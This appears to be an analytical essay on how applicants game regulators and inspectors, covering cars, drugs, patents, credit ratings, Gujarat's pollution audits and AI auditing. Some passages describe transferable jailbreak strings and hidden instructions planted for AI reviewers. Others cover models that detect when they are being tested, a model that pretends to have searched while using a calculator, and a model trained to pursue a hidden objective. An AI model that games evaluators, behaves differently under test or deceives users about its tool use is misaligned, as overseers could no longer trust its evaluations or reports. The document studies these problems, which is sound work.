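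Even an approval model that has learned an inspector's habits can't predict a fair random draw. Random selection is therefore more durable than a secret rule, and easier to defend because everybody knows the standard. It still can't reveal a fault that none of the 1,000 items covers. In He's simulation of firms and regulators, randomising the audits added little once the regulator also checked outcomes.

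### When the approver also uses a model

In June 2025 the FDA gave its staff Elsa, an assistant built on a language model. The agency said Elsa could summarise side-effect reports, compare drug labels, speed up reviews of trial protocols and help choose sites to inspect. The following month, some employees told CNN that Elsa had made up studies. The FDA introduced Elsa to assist reviewers rather than decide on approvals, so a company that learned how to get favourable output from it would still have to convince people.

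An applicant with a model similar to the approver's can test drafts on it. Press reports in 2025 said that Elsa, the FDA's AI tool, ran on Anthropic's Claude, which drug companies could also license. A company could ask such a model to criticise an application as an FDA reviewer would, revise the text, and repeat this a thousand times before filing. A limit on resubmissions wouldn't prevent this, because the FDA would see only the last version.

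Rehearsal can be useful if it leads the applicant to fix a real fault, as Honolulu's compulsory pre-check can, but not if the applicant changes only how it describes the product. The applicant's copy of the approver's model is also imperfect. An applicant who picks the best of a thousand drafts by the copy's scores partly selects for the copy's mistakes, so the approver's model will probably score the winning draft lower than the copy did.

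Some of this risk is already real. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues found strings of text that made small open models obey harmful requests, then tried them on commercial models whose workings they couldn't see. The success rate ranged from about 2% on one model to nearly 90% on another. All those models are now obsolete, but the experiment showed that a trick developed on one model can work on a different one. In July 2025, Nikkei found 17 research manuscripts containing hidden instructions to AI reviewers, such as an instruction to give only a positive review. Some authors had therefore tried to game AI reviewers, but the finding doesn't show that they succeeded. There is no documented case of a company winning approval for a worse drug by practicing on a copy of the FDA's model.

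There is a second risk if the approver trains its model on its own past approvals. If some bad products won approval through gaming, a model trained to imitate those decisions would learn to approve products for the same features. Even a model that matched the past reviewers' decisions perfectly would repeat their mistakes. The FDA has said that it doesn't train Elsa on companies' submissions, which avoids this risk.

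The IRS partly solves this problem by building its audit scores from audits of randomly chosen returns. The scores therefore reflect what auditors found across all kinds of taxpayers, not just those the agency previously suspected. Auditors can still miss well-hidden income, and the scores won't reflect that income.

Even good training data go out of date once applicants respond to the model. Juan Perdomo and colleagues developed a general theory of this problem in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction *performative* when using it changes what it predicts, and they study what happens when somebody keeps retraining the model on the changed data.

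Suppose applicants exaggerate their scores by 10 points. The approver notices and subtracts 10 from everyone, and applicants respond by exaggerating half a point more for every point subtracted. If the approver keeps updating its subtraction to match, exaggeration rises to 15, then 17.5, and eventually settles at 20. If applicants added 1.2 points for every point subtracted, it would rise to 22, then 36.4, and never settle. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that, under certain mathematical conditions, retraining a model settles down if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model, and may not if they respond strongly. They also tested the idea in a credit-scoring simulation, but nobody has shown whether applicants respond weakly enough for real approvers' models to settle.

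The process can settle down without working well. At 20 points, the approver's corrections are right on average, so its model looks accurate, but applicants are exaggerating twice as much as they did at the start. Frankel and Kartik's approver, who kept refitting the rule to new data, had the same problem.

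## Does checking results after approval work better than a harder test?

Fresh questions and random draws make a test harder to anticipate, but the approver still judges the product before anyone uses it. A *later check* instead measures the product in real use and has consequences for the applicant. Examples include confirmatory drug trials and metered building ratings. The two approaches can be compared more closely for cars, because European regulators have both toughened the test and measured cars after approval.

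For years, European regulators approved cars after measuring their carbon dioxide (CO2) and nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions only in a laboratory. CO2 warms the climate, and a car emits it in proportion to the fuel it burns. NOx harms people's lungs, and a car can emit a lot of it while burning little fuel.

### Legal tuning

In the laboratory, a driver runs the car on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds, which every carmaker knows. Under Europe's old test, a company could legally pump up the tyres, tape over the gaps around the doors and start with a fully charged battery. It could also fit a system that stops the engine when the car stands still. This does save fuel, but the car stood still for almost a quarter of the old test, so the official figure probably improved more than most drivers' fuel bills did.

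*On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026), a report from the research group ICCT, tracked over two decades how much more CO2 cars emitted on the road than in the laboratory. The gap grew from about 4% for cars registered in 2001 to about 37% for those registered in 2016.

From 2017 Europe phased in a more realistic laboratory test, and earlier ICCT studies put the gap between official and real-world fuel use at only about 8% for cars registered in 2018. The gap has since widened. For cars registered in 2023, it is 11–12% based on drivers' own fuel records and 19% based on meters built into the cars. The drivers who keep records mostly own their cars, while the meters also cover company cars. The harder test therefore helped a lot at first, then became somewhat less effective. This would fit with carmakers learning the new test, though changes in driving or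 in the mix of cars may also have contributed.

### Volkswagen's software

Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected the laboratory test from clues such as the speed, the air pressure and a steering wheel that hardly moved. The software ran the exhaust-cleaning system properly during a test but cut it back on the road, where NOx rose to as much as 40 times the American limit. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

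Outsiders discovered Volkswagen's excess emissions by testing its cars on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation paid researchers at West Virginia University, on a budget of well under $100,000, to drive three diesel cars with measuring equipment in the back. In 2014 they reported that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens had passed laboratory tests in California. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulator retested them and still found too much NOx. In September 2015, after American regulators threatened not to approve its next year's models, Volkswagen admitted that its software had cheated the laboratory tests.

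Taping the doors and recognising the test are both gaming, since neither makes the car cleaner when its owner drives it. The rules allowed taping, but American and European law both banned software that weakens emission controls outside the test. The legality of a third practice was disputed. Many European diesels had software that reduced exhaust cleaning in cool weather, which carmakers said protected the engine. The EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that such software is generally illegal if it reduces cleaning for most of the year.

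### What road tests changed

The European limit for NOx from new diesel cars has been 80 milligrams per kilometre since 2014. Germany's environment agency estimated in 2017 that cars approved under that limit emitted about 507 on the road. Volkswagen's software can't explain all of the excess, because other companies' cars also far exceeded the limit.

In September 2017, Europe began requiring new models to pass a road test as well. A driver takes the car through town, country and motorway traffic for 90 minutes to two hours, with portable equipment attached to the exhaust. The limit was 168 milligrams at first and later fell to about 114. In 2019 the German agency's early measurements put diesels approved under the new rules at about 50 milligrams, roughly a tenth of the earlier figure.

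The scandal, the lawsuits and the threat of city driving bans must have had some effect too. Even so, the harder test was a clear success. The road test works because it closely resembles ordinary driving. Traffic and weather vary, so a company can't tune the car to one pattern of speeds, and the most reliable way to pass is to fit an exhaust system that works. The test still covers only a limited range of temperatures and driving styles, and a car may pollute much more outside that range.

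### Fuel meters with few consequences

For CO2 emissions from cars, Europe kept the laboratory test and added measurements of fuel use on the road. New cars have had to carry fuel meters since 2021, according to the European Environment Agency, and the European Commission must use the data to monitor whether the official values remain representative. National authorities must also test cars already in use to verify their official values, according to a European Commission report. These tests can show that a car doesn't match its official values, but not that the laboratory procedure misrepresents real driving.

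The meters showed the largest gap in *plug-in hybrids*, which have both an engine and a battery that owners can charge from the mains. Díaz and colleagues found that those registered in 2021 emitted 265% more CO2 than their official figure, and those registered in 2023 emitted 401% more. The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating* reports an analysis by the campaign group Transport & Environment of 220,000 cars registered in 2024. The cars emitted an average of 145 grams of CO2 per kilometre, against an official figure of 24. Actual emissions had risen from 138 grams a year earlier, while the official figure had fallen from 28.

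Most of the gap comes from the *utility factor*, the share of driving that the rule assumes owners do on electricity. *Good on Paper* (LeRaffl, 2026) gives the example of a car that emits almost nothing on its battery and 160 grams on petrol. Its official figure is 40 grams if the utility factor is 75% and 120 grams if it is 25%. Many owners charge their cars far less often than the rule assumes.

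If a carmaker's fleet exceeds its CO2 limit, the company pays €95 per excess gram for every car it registered that year. Officially counting one hybrid at 24 grams instead of 145 therefore saves such a company about €11,500 in fines.

The Commission planned to correct the utility factor on 29 November 2026. The day before, it proposed delaying the correction until 2030 for hybrids that can travel at least 80 kilometres on electricity, according to Tuoi Tre News' *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (2026). The Commission argues that the delay gives carmakers time to invest and rewards them for longer electric ranges. EU governments and the European Parliament can still object. The Commission says it will regularly update the factor from 2030 using data from real driving.

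For now, the fines still depend on the official figures. Between 2018 and 2023, the official average emissions of new cars that weren't fully electric fell by 16%, but Díaz and colleagues estimate that their emissions on the road fell by 1%. Measuring real use showed how large the gap was but didn't give carmakers much reason to close it.

There is some evidence from the United States that penalties for inaccurate fuel figures help. Sonnenseite's *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high* includes a 2017 statement that the gap between official and real-world fuel consumption had grown much less there than in Europe, and that the fuel figures given to American buyers were very accurate. American regulators adjust those figures to better reflect real driving, which accounts for much of the accuracy. They also test cars themselves. In 2014, Hyundai and Kia agreed to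 a $100 million penalty for overstating their cars' fuel economy.

### When a bad result isn't the applicant's fault

Carmakers can fairly object that they don't control whether owners plug in their cars. A bad result may come from a bad product or from circumstances, and an approver who looks only at results can't tell which.

*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) studies this problem for algorithms, such as one a lender uses to predict which borrowers will default. A lender that wants to take more risk than its regulator would like might build a model that underestimates defaults. The regulator can't fully understand a complex model and sees only a simplified description of it. The regulator could restrict lenders in advance to models simple enough to read in full, or allow any model and audit it after use.

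Restricting the model prevents the distortion but also stops an honest lender from adapting to new information. Suppose the harm to society from an error equals the square of its size. If an unrestricted lender would distort its predictions by 2 percentage points, the harm is 4. If a simple model typically misses by 3 points because the economy has changed, the harm is 9, so leaving the lender unrestricted is better. If the distortion is 4 points, the harm rises to 16 and restriction is better, unless an audit can bring the distortion back below 3 points. In Blattner and colleagues' model, leaving the algorithm unrestricted is best as long as the distortion is small compared with the uncertainty about the world.

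The audit also has to target the kind of distortion the lender is tempted to introduce, because a summary of what drives the average prediction can miss a distortion that affects only risky borrowers. A targeted audit can remove the distortion entirely, provided the lender doesn't have more ways to distort the model than the audit can examine.

Judging lenders only by how many loans go bad is generally not the best policy in this model. An honest lender might refuse every risky applicant so that a recession couldn't make it fail the check. Similarly, a carmaker charged for all the petrol its hybrids burn might stop selling them to companies that pay for their drivers' fuel. A better check might compare its hybrids with rivals' hybrids that similar people drive.

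### How large a penalty has to be

The lending model assumes an infinite penalty for failing the audit. Real penalties are finite, and the economist Gary Becker set out the usual way to analyze them in 1968. Gaming becomes unprofitable when the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the gain. If gaming earns a company $20 million and the chance of detection is 10%, the penalty must exceed $200 million. If a court also confiscates the $20 million, the fine only needs to exceed $180 million.

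A penalty can deter applicants only if they expect it beforehand. Volkswagen's fines, settlements and repairs cost it more than €30 billion, or about €2,700 for each affected car. If its managers had put the chance of detection at 1%, the expected cost would have been only €27 a car, probably much less than better exhaust equipment would have cost.

Better detection reduces the penalty needed. With a reliable meter in every car, the chance of detecting a high average is close to 100%, so a penalty slightly above the company's gain would be enough, and the regulator wouldn't need to threaten the company with ruin.

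Even a large penalty also can't take more than a company owns. If a firm is worth $30 million, its expected loss at a 10% chance of detection is at most $3 million. The $20 million gain would still be worth the risk unless the chance of detection rose above 67%.

Delay weakens the threat further. To a company that discounts future money by 10% a year, a $200 million penalty in eight years is worth about $93 million today. The penalty would have to be about $429 million to match an immediate one of $200 million. The managers who made the decision may also have left by then. A German court convicted four former Volkswagen managers in May 2025, almost ten years after the company admitted cheating on emissions tests.

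Even a large, certain and quick penalty can't help people the product has already killed, or recall an AI model that the public has been able to download. It also doesn't deter honest mistakes, because a company that expects its product to pass has no reason to hold it back. The makers of the heart drugs that raised death rates could have believed in them completely.

### Bonds, insurance and provisional approval

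A *bond* addresses the risk that an applicant won't have enough money to pay a penalty later. The applicant deposits money before selling the product and loses it if the product fails the later check. Since 1977, American coal companies have had to post bonds before mining to guarantee that they will restore the land. But regulators let some large companies rely on their own financial strength instead, and several of these went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016.

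Bonds can also keep out good applicants, because a small firm may be unable to raise $200 million however good its product is. If the check wrongly fails 2% of good products, an honest firm that posts the bond loses $4 million on average. If the check has a 50% chance of detecting gaming, the bond needs to be only a little above $40 million, and the same error rate costs the honest firm about $800,000 on average.

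Compulsory insurance lets small firms spread the cost, and it gives insurers a reason to inspect products and charge more for risky ones. But an insurer that can't tell good products from bad ones will charge everyone the same, so careful companies pay for the losses of careless ones. An insurer that does inspect needs its own criteria, which applicants can also learn to game.

Provisional approval limits the harm while the evidence comes in. If a company may sell only a tenth of its planned volume at first, its gain from gaming falls to about $2 million, and a $20 million penalty with a 10% chance of detection is enough to deter it. But a small launch also produces less evidence. If a product seriously harms one user in 10,000, a launch to 1,000 people has only about a 10% chance of revealing any case. The approver must also be willing to withdraw a product that people have started to rely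 on.

### Replaying real conversations

Every check after approval exposes some users to the product. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's method for estimating, before release, how an AI model will behave in real use. The researchers take randomly chosen conversations between users and an earlier model, with identifying details removed. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or deceiving the user about a tool. If 25 of every 100,000 simulated replies are hateful, the forecast for real use is also 25 per 100,000. After release, the same grader measures the real rate to check the forecast.

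The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. They compared their simulation with OpenAI's usual test, which uses difficult prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

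Those percentages represent 12 correct predictions out of 13 for the simulation and 7 out of 13 for the difficult prompts. Nine of the 13 cases were reconstructions of earlier releases. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the test couldn't predict any change. With the smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

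The replayed conversations also gave the model fewer signs that it was being tested than ordinary tests did. A detector built on GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of ordinary tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. On this and two other measures of test awareness, the rates for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones.

Coding agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on files and online services. In a separate experiment, the researchers had another model imitate the tool responses a coding agent receives. A judge shown one real and one imitated transcript initially picked the imitation as real 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitating model could use the original files, past tool responses and other aids.

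### A forecast that can turn out wrong

Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results. The next table shows some of them, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
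| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers traced most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real system, which they say engineers can probably reduce.

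On average, the simulation scored no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2, though it came closer in 11 of the 20 categories. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it came closer in 8. Developers most need a warning about these large changes, but they can't know in advance which categories will have them.

Readers can see these failures because the team publicly registered its predictions and scoring method. It filed the first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, and revised them on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team saw the results. It later corrected an error in the calculation for the difficult prompts and a wrongly copied figure for GPT-5.2, both of which had made the simulation look better. Without the registered versions, outsiders would have found it much harder to tell a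 corrected mistake from a forecast adjusted to fit the outcome.

A developer can do the same for each release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) predicted that about 0.056% of the model's replies would break its harassment policy before other safeguards intervened. The company warned that such estimates can be significantly biased, but a specific figure can at least be proved wrong, unlike a statement that the model "performs well on safety tests".

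OpenAI still uses the method. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra triggered about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. A disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Old conversations may also never prompt a new model to use an ability its predecessor lacked.

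Outsiders can make rougher forecasts from public conversations. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The resulting forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's private data, and 64% of the time the forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less. But only OpenAI could compare those forecasts with the real rates, because that requires access to its users' conversations.

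There is no penalty for getting these forecasts wrong. If an approver penalised only underestimates, a developer that expected 50 violations per 100,000 replies would have reason to forecast 200. The researchers' scoring method penalises errors in both directions, and a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the rate it really expects. An approver that used this method would still have to decide how much misbehaviour to accept.

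## Does it matter who chooses and pays the inspector?

Many applicants choose and pay their own examiner. This gives the examiner a reason to please them even without bribery, because one who fails too many products may stop getting work. The certifier in the Grenfell case, for example, accepted wording that suited its customers. The designs so far assume that whoever runs a test or a later check wants an accurate result.

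Forecasts make the problem worse because applicants can use them to find the most lenient inspector as well as to learn what inspectors want. Suppose five inspectors each pass 90% of good products. Two of them pass 5% of bad products, two pass 10% and one passes 20%. If 500 good and 500 bad products go to inspectors at random, 450 good ones and 50 bad ones pass, so approval validity is 90%. If every maker of a bad product identifies and hires the most lenient inspector, 100 bad ones pass and validity falls to 82%, although no inspector's standards have changed.

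The lenient inspector now also gets 600 of the 1,000 applications, assuming makers of good products still choose at random. Each of the other four gets 100, half as many as before, and their easiest way to win back customers is to become more lenient too.

Letting applicants choose their inspector means a builder isn't stuck with an office that is slow or incompetent, and competition between inspectors can lower fees. But applicants can also use that choice to avoid strict inspectors.

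### Steering a patent application

Applicants for American patents can't choose their examiner, but they can influence who it will be. The patent office sends each application to a unit that specialises in its technology. The office's records are largely public, so anyone can work out how often each unit and examiner grants a patent. Companies such as LexisNexis and Juristat sell these allowance rates, along with tools that predict which unit a draft will go to.

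Patent examiners differ in how readily they grant patents, for reasons unrelated to the inventions. In 2012 Mark Lemley and Bhaven Sampat reported that more experienced examiners cited fewer earlier inventions and granted more patents. Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman found in 2017 that examiners granted more patents when a promotion left them less time for each application, and that the extra patents seemed weaker than average. An application may therefore succeed because a lenient examiner didn't search hard enough for a reason to refuse it.

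In 2014 the Supreme Court made it harder to patent abstract ideas carried out on a computer, and patent office units that handled business methods began to refuse most applications. An applicant with software for pricing insurance had a strong reason to describe it as a data-processing system, so it would go to a computing unit. Changing only the description would be gaming the system, but the applicant might also add technical detail or claim less, which could make the patent clearer and more likely to hold up in court.

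There is little public evidence on how often steering works or whether it leads to worse patents. Steering gives the applicant less control than choosing an examiner would, because the applicant still can't pick a person within the unit.

### Shopping for a credit rating

Companies that issue bonds usually choose and pay the agency that rates them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, Standard & Poor's also let bankers run its rating software, CDO Evaluator, on a planned bundle of debts, so they could adjust the bundle until it just earned the rating they wanted.

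Choosing between agencies can inflate ratings even if every agency is honest, just as publishing only the best of several test results inflates an AI model's score. With three agencies and random errors as large as those in the Chatbot Arena example, the highest score would average about 8.5 points too high.

The official American inquiry into the financial crisis reported that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Wrong assumptions about house prices caused much of that failure, so it doesn't show how much harm the conflict of interest did. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites more direct evidence from Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that charged the companies and one that charged investors. The ratings differed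 more when the agency that charged companies probably had more business at stake.

A 2008 agreement with New York's attorney general required issuers to pay rating agencies upfront, so that an agency's fee would depend less on giving a favourable rating. But an issuer that can forecast ratings well can avoid a strict agency without asking it for one.

For many years, developers in England could hire a private inspector instead of using the local council. Since October 2023, they have had no choice for new residential blocks at least 18 metres or seven storeys tall, which a national regulator now handles. Removing the choice doesn't guarantee careful inspections, since the local council's own inspectors passed the refurbishment of Grenfell Tower.

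### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether these incentives matter comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there that could pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state regulator. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure the pollution in its smoke and wastewater.

As safeguards, the rules required auditors to hold a licence, which they could lose for a false report, and barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories in the study's comparison group paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At those prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

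Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 factories in 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned about half of the factories to the new system, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the report said.
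- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at factories under the old system. The auditors of those factories hadn't been told to expect this. The next table compares what auditors reported with what the colleges found, for all pollutants combined. The figures are approximate, and "just inside the limit" means between 75% and 100% of it.

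| Share of readings | Old system: auditors | Old system: repeat visits | New system: auditors | New system: repeat visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |
| Just inside the limit | 37% | 10% | 18% | 9% |

Under the old system, the auditors overstated the share of readings within the limit by 29 percentage points across all pollutants. For particles in boiler smoke, they reported 93% of factories within the limit, when the true figure was 41%. The new system cut the overall overstatement to about 5 points.

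The auditors' readings bunched just inside the limit, as the Irish energy certificates did just inside a better grade. Repeat visits showed that the true readings were much more spread out, so the bunching can't be mainly due to factories cutting pollution only as far as the law required. Auditors even reported some factories as dirtier than they were, perhaps because it was cheaper to write down a number just inside the limit than to measure a very low one.

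Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the factories in the new system. The improvement therefore didn't come just from recruiting more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that factories in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, than the others. The difference was clear for water pollution but not for air pollution. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of it, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

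Most of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest factories, so the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, so those factories had the most to lose from an honest report. In the year before the experiment, it cut off power or water at about a tenth of the factories in the study. Honest reports would probably have had much less effect if nobody had acted on them.

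### Which part of the reform worked?

Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package because they had too few factories to test each one separately. The experiment therefore can't show whether random assignment would have worked alone, or whether repeat measurements would have been enough while factories still chose their auditors.

Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. This suggests that the pay had its own effect, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing, so something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors under the old system also reported more accurately soon after a repeat visit to one of their factories, which is tentative evidence that the visits mattered.

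The parts also seem to support each other. If factories had still chosen their auditors, an auditor known for leniency would have kept getting work even if checks sometimes exposed errors. If the researchers had assigned auditors without checking their work, a factory could have bribed its auditor. An auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring has a reason to make up numbers, no matter who chose the auditor.

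The experiment lasted two years, so it doesn't show whether factories and auditors would eventually have found ways around the new system. Under both systems, factories knew the audit dates in advance and could run their pollution controls properly on those days. Duflo and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

### Auditors for AI companies

On 29 September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A company monitors its models with internal controls, an internal team checks that those controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator assesses them independently. A committee of independent board directors receives the reports and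 makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord originally set no dates. The companies have now agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, according to a Reuters report of 4 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post). They are to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the same date. The pledges are still voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

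The next table compares these terms with both systems in Gujarat. "No rule reported" means that published accounts of the accord mention none.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | Random assignment | The company |
| Who pays | The factory | A central pool, at a fixed rate | No rule reported, so presumably the company |
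| Repeat measurements | No routine checks | A random 20% | No rule reported |
| Pay for accuracy | No | Yes, in the second year | No rule reported |
| Who receives the report | The factory and the regulator | The factory and the regulator | A committee of the company's board |

On these terms, the accord is closer to Gujarat's old system than to its new one, and in some ways weaker than either. Gujarat licensed its auditors and sent their reports to a regulator that could close a factory. The accounts of the accord don't mention a licence or any limit on a company's power to dismiss its auditor. They also don't specify the auditor's access to models, staff or records, so each company can presumably settle these terms in its own contract. The European Commission can appoint its own experts to evaluate a model.

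Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that had helped design its controls, or agree on a scope too narrow to cover the main risks. The timetable makes the first problem more likely, because companies are to hire their auditors a month before their minimum standards are due and may ask the auditors for advice on writing those standards.

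Another auditor argues in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) that rules would also protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both writers have a commercial interest in such rules, and Desai's firm sells AI audits. But the prices in Gujarat suggest that undercutting is a real danger when customers want a favourable report more than an accurate one.

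The comparison with Gujarat may be too pessimistic. These six companies attract far more attention than a textile factory does, and an auditor that approved a model that later caused serious harm could lose its reputation. The companies also have less reason to shop for a lenient auditor, because they don't need an auditor's approval to release a model, and their directors may want to know about problems. Pressure to find a lenient auditor could grow if customers or governments begin to rely on the reports. According to Mascellino, the accord says that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, calling the accord "a start".

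A modest improvement would be to let the board committee, rather than the managers, hire and dismiss the auditor. American law already requires this for the financial auditors of listed companies, and a separate body oversees those auditors. The company still pays, but its managers can't easily replace an auditor who finds fault with their work.

### Are there enough auditors?

A practical objection to assigning auditors at random is that few people can competently examine the most advanced AI models, and many of those people have worked for the developers or depend on them for access. In Gujarat, dozens of licensed audit firms could all take the same readings. If only three organisations can test an AI model for dangerous abilities, and only one of them has the right experts, a random draw will usually produce a worse audit. Desai notes that understanding how models behave and auditing a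 company's controls take different skills, and people with one set of skills can't necessarily judge everything.

However, six companies don't need dozens of auditors. An outside body could choose among the few that are qualified for each task and rotate them, or combine technical evaluators from one organisation with professional auditors from another. Paying auditors from a central pool doesn't require extra experts. A government body such as the UK's AISI could also repeat a sample of the tests. Better pay may attract more auditors. In Gujarat, where the new system paid well by local standards, more audit firms applied than it needed. But training an expert in AI safety takes longer than hiring another team to sample waste water, so higher fees would help only gradually.

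Deciding whether an auditor was right is a harder problem. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same chimney with the same equipment, but two competent AI evaluators can disagree about whether a model is safe. Paying them to agree might only teach them to use the same tests.

Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative in which whoever pays for the audit secretly changes something and checks whether the auditor reports it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tried something similar in 2025. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to work out what it was. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model, failed.

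An approver could use planted flaws like this to license auditors or set their pay, without knowing whether the real model is safe. The result also suggests that access can matter as much as independence, though only one team worked without access. The method favours auditors who are good at finding the kinds of flaws people think to plant. If the same kinds kept coming up, auditors could learn to look only for those.
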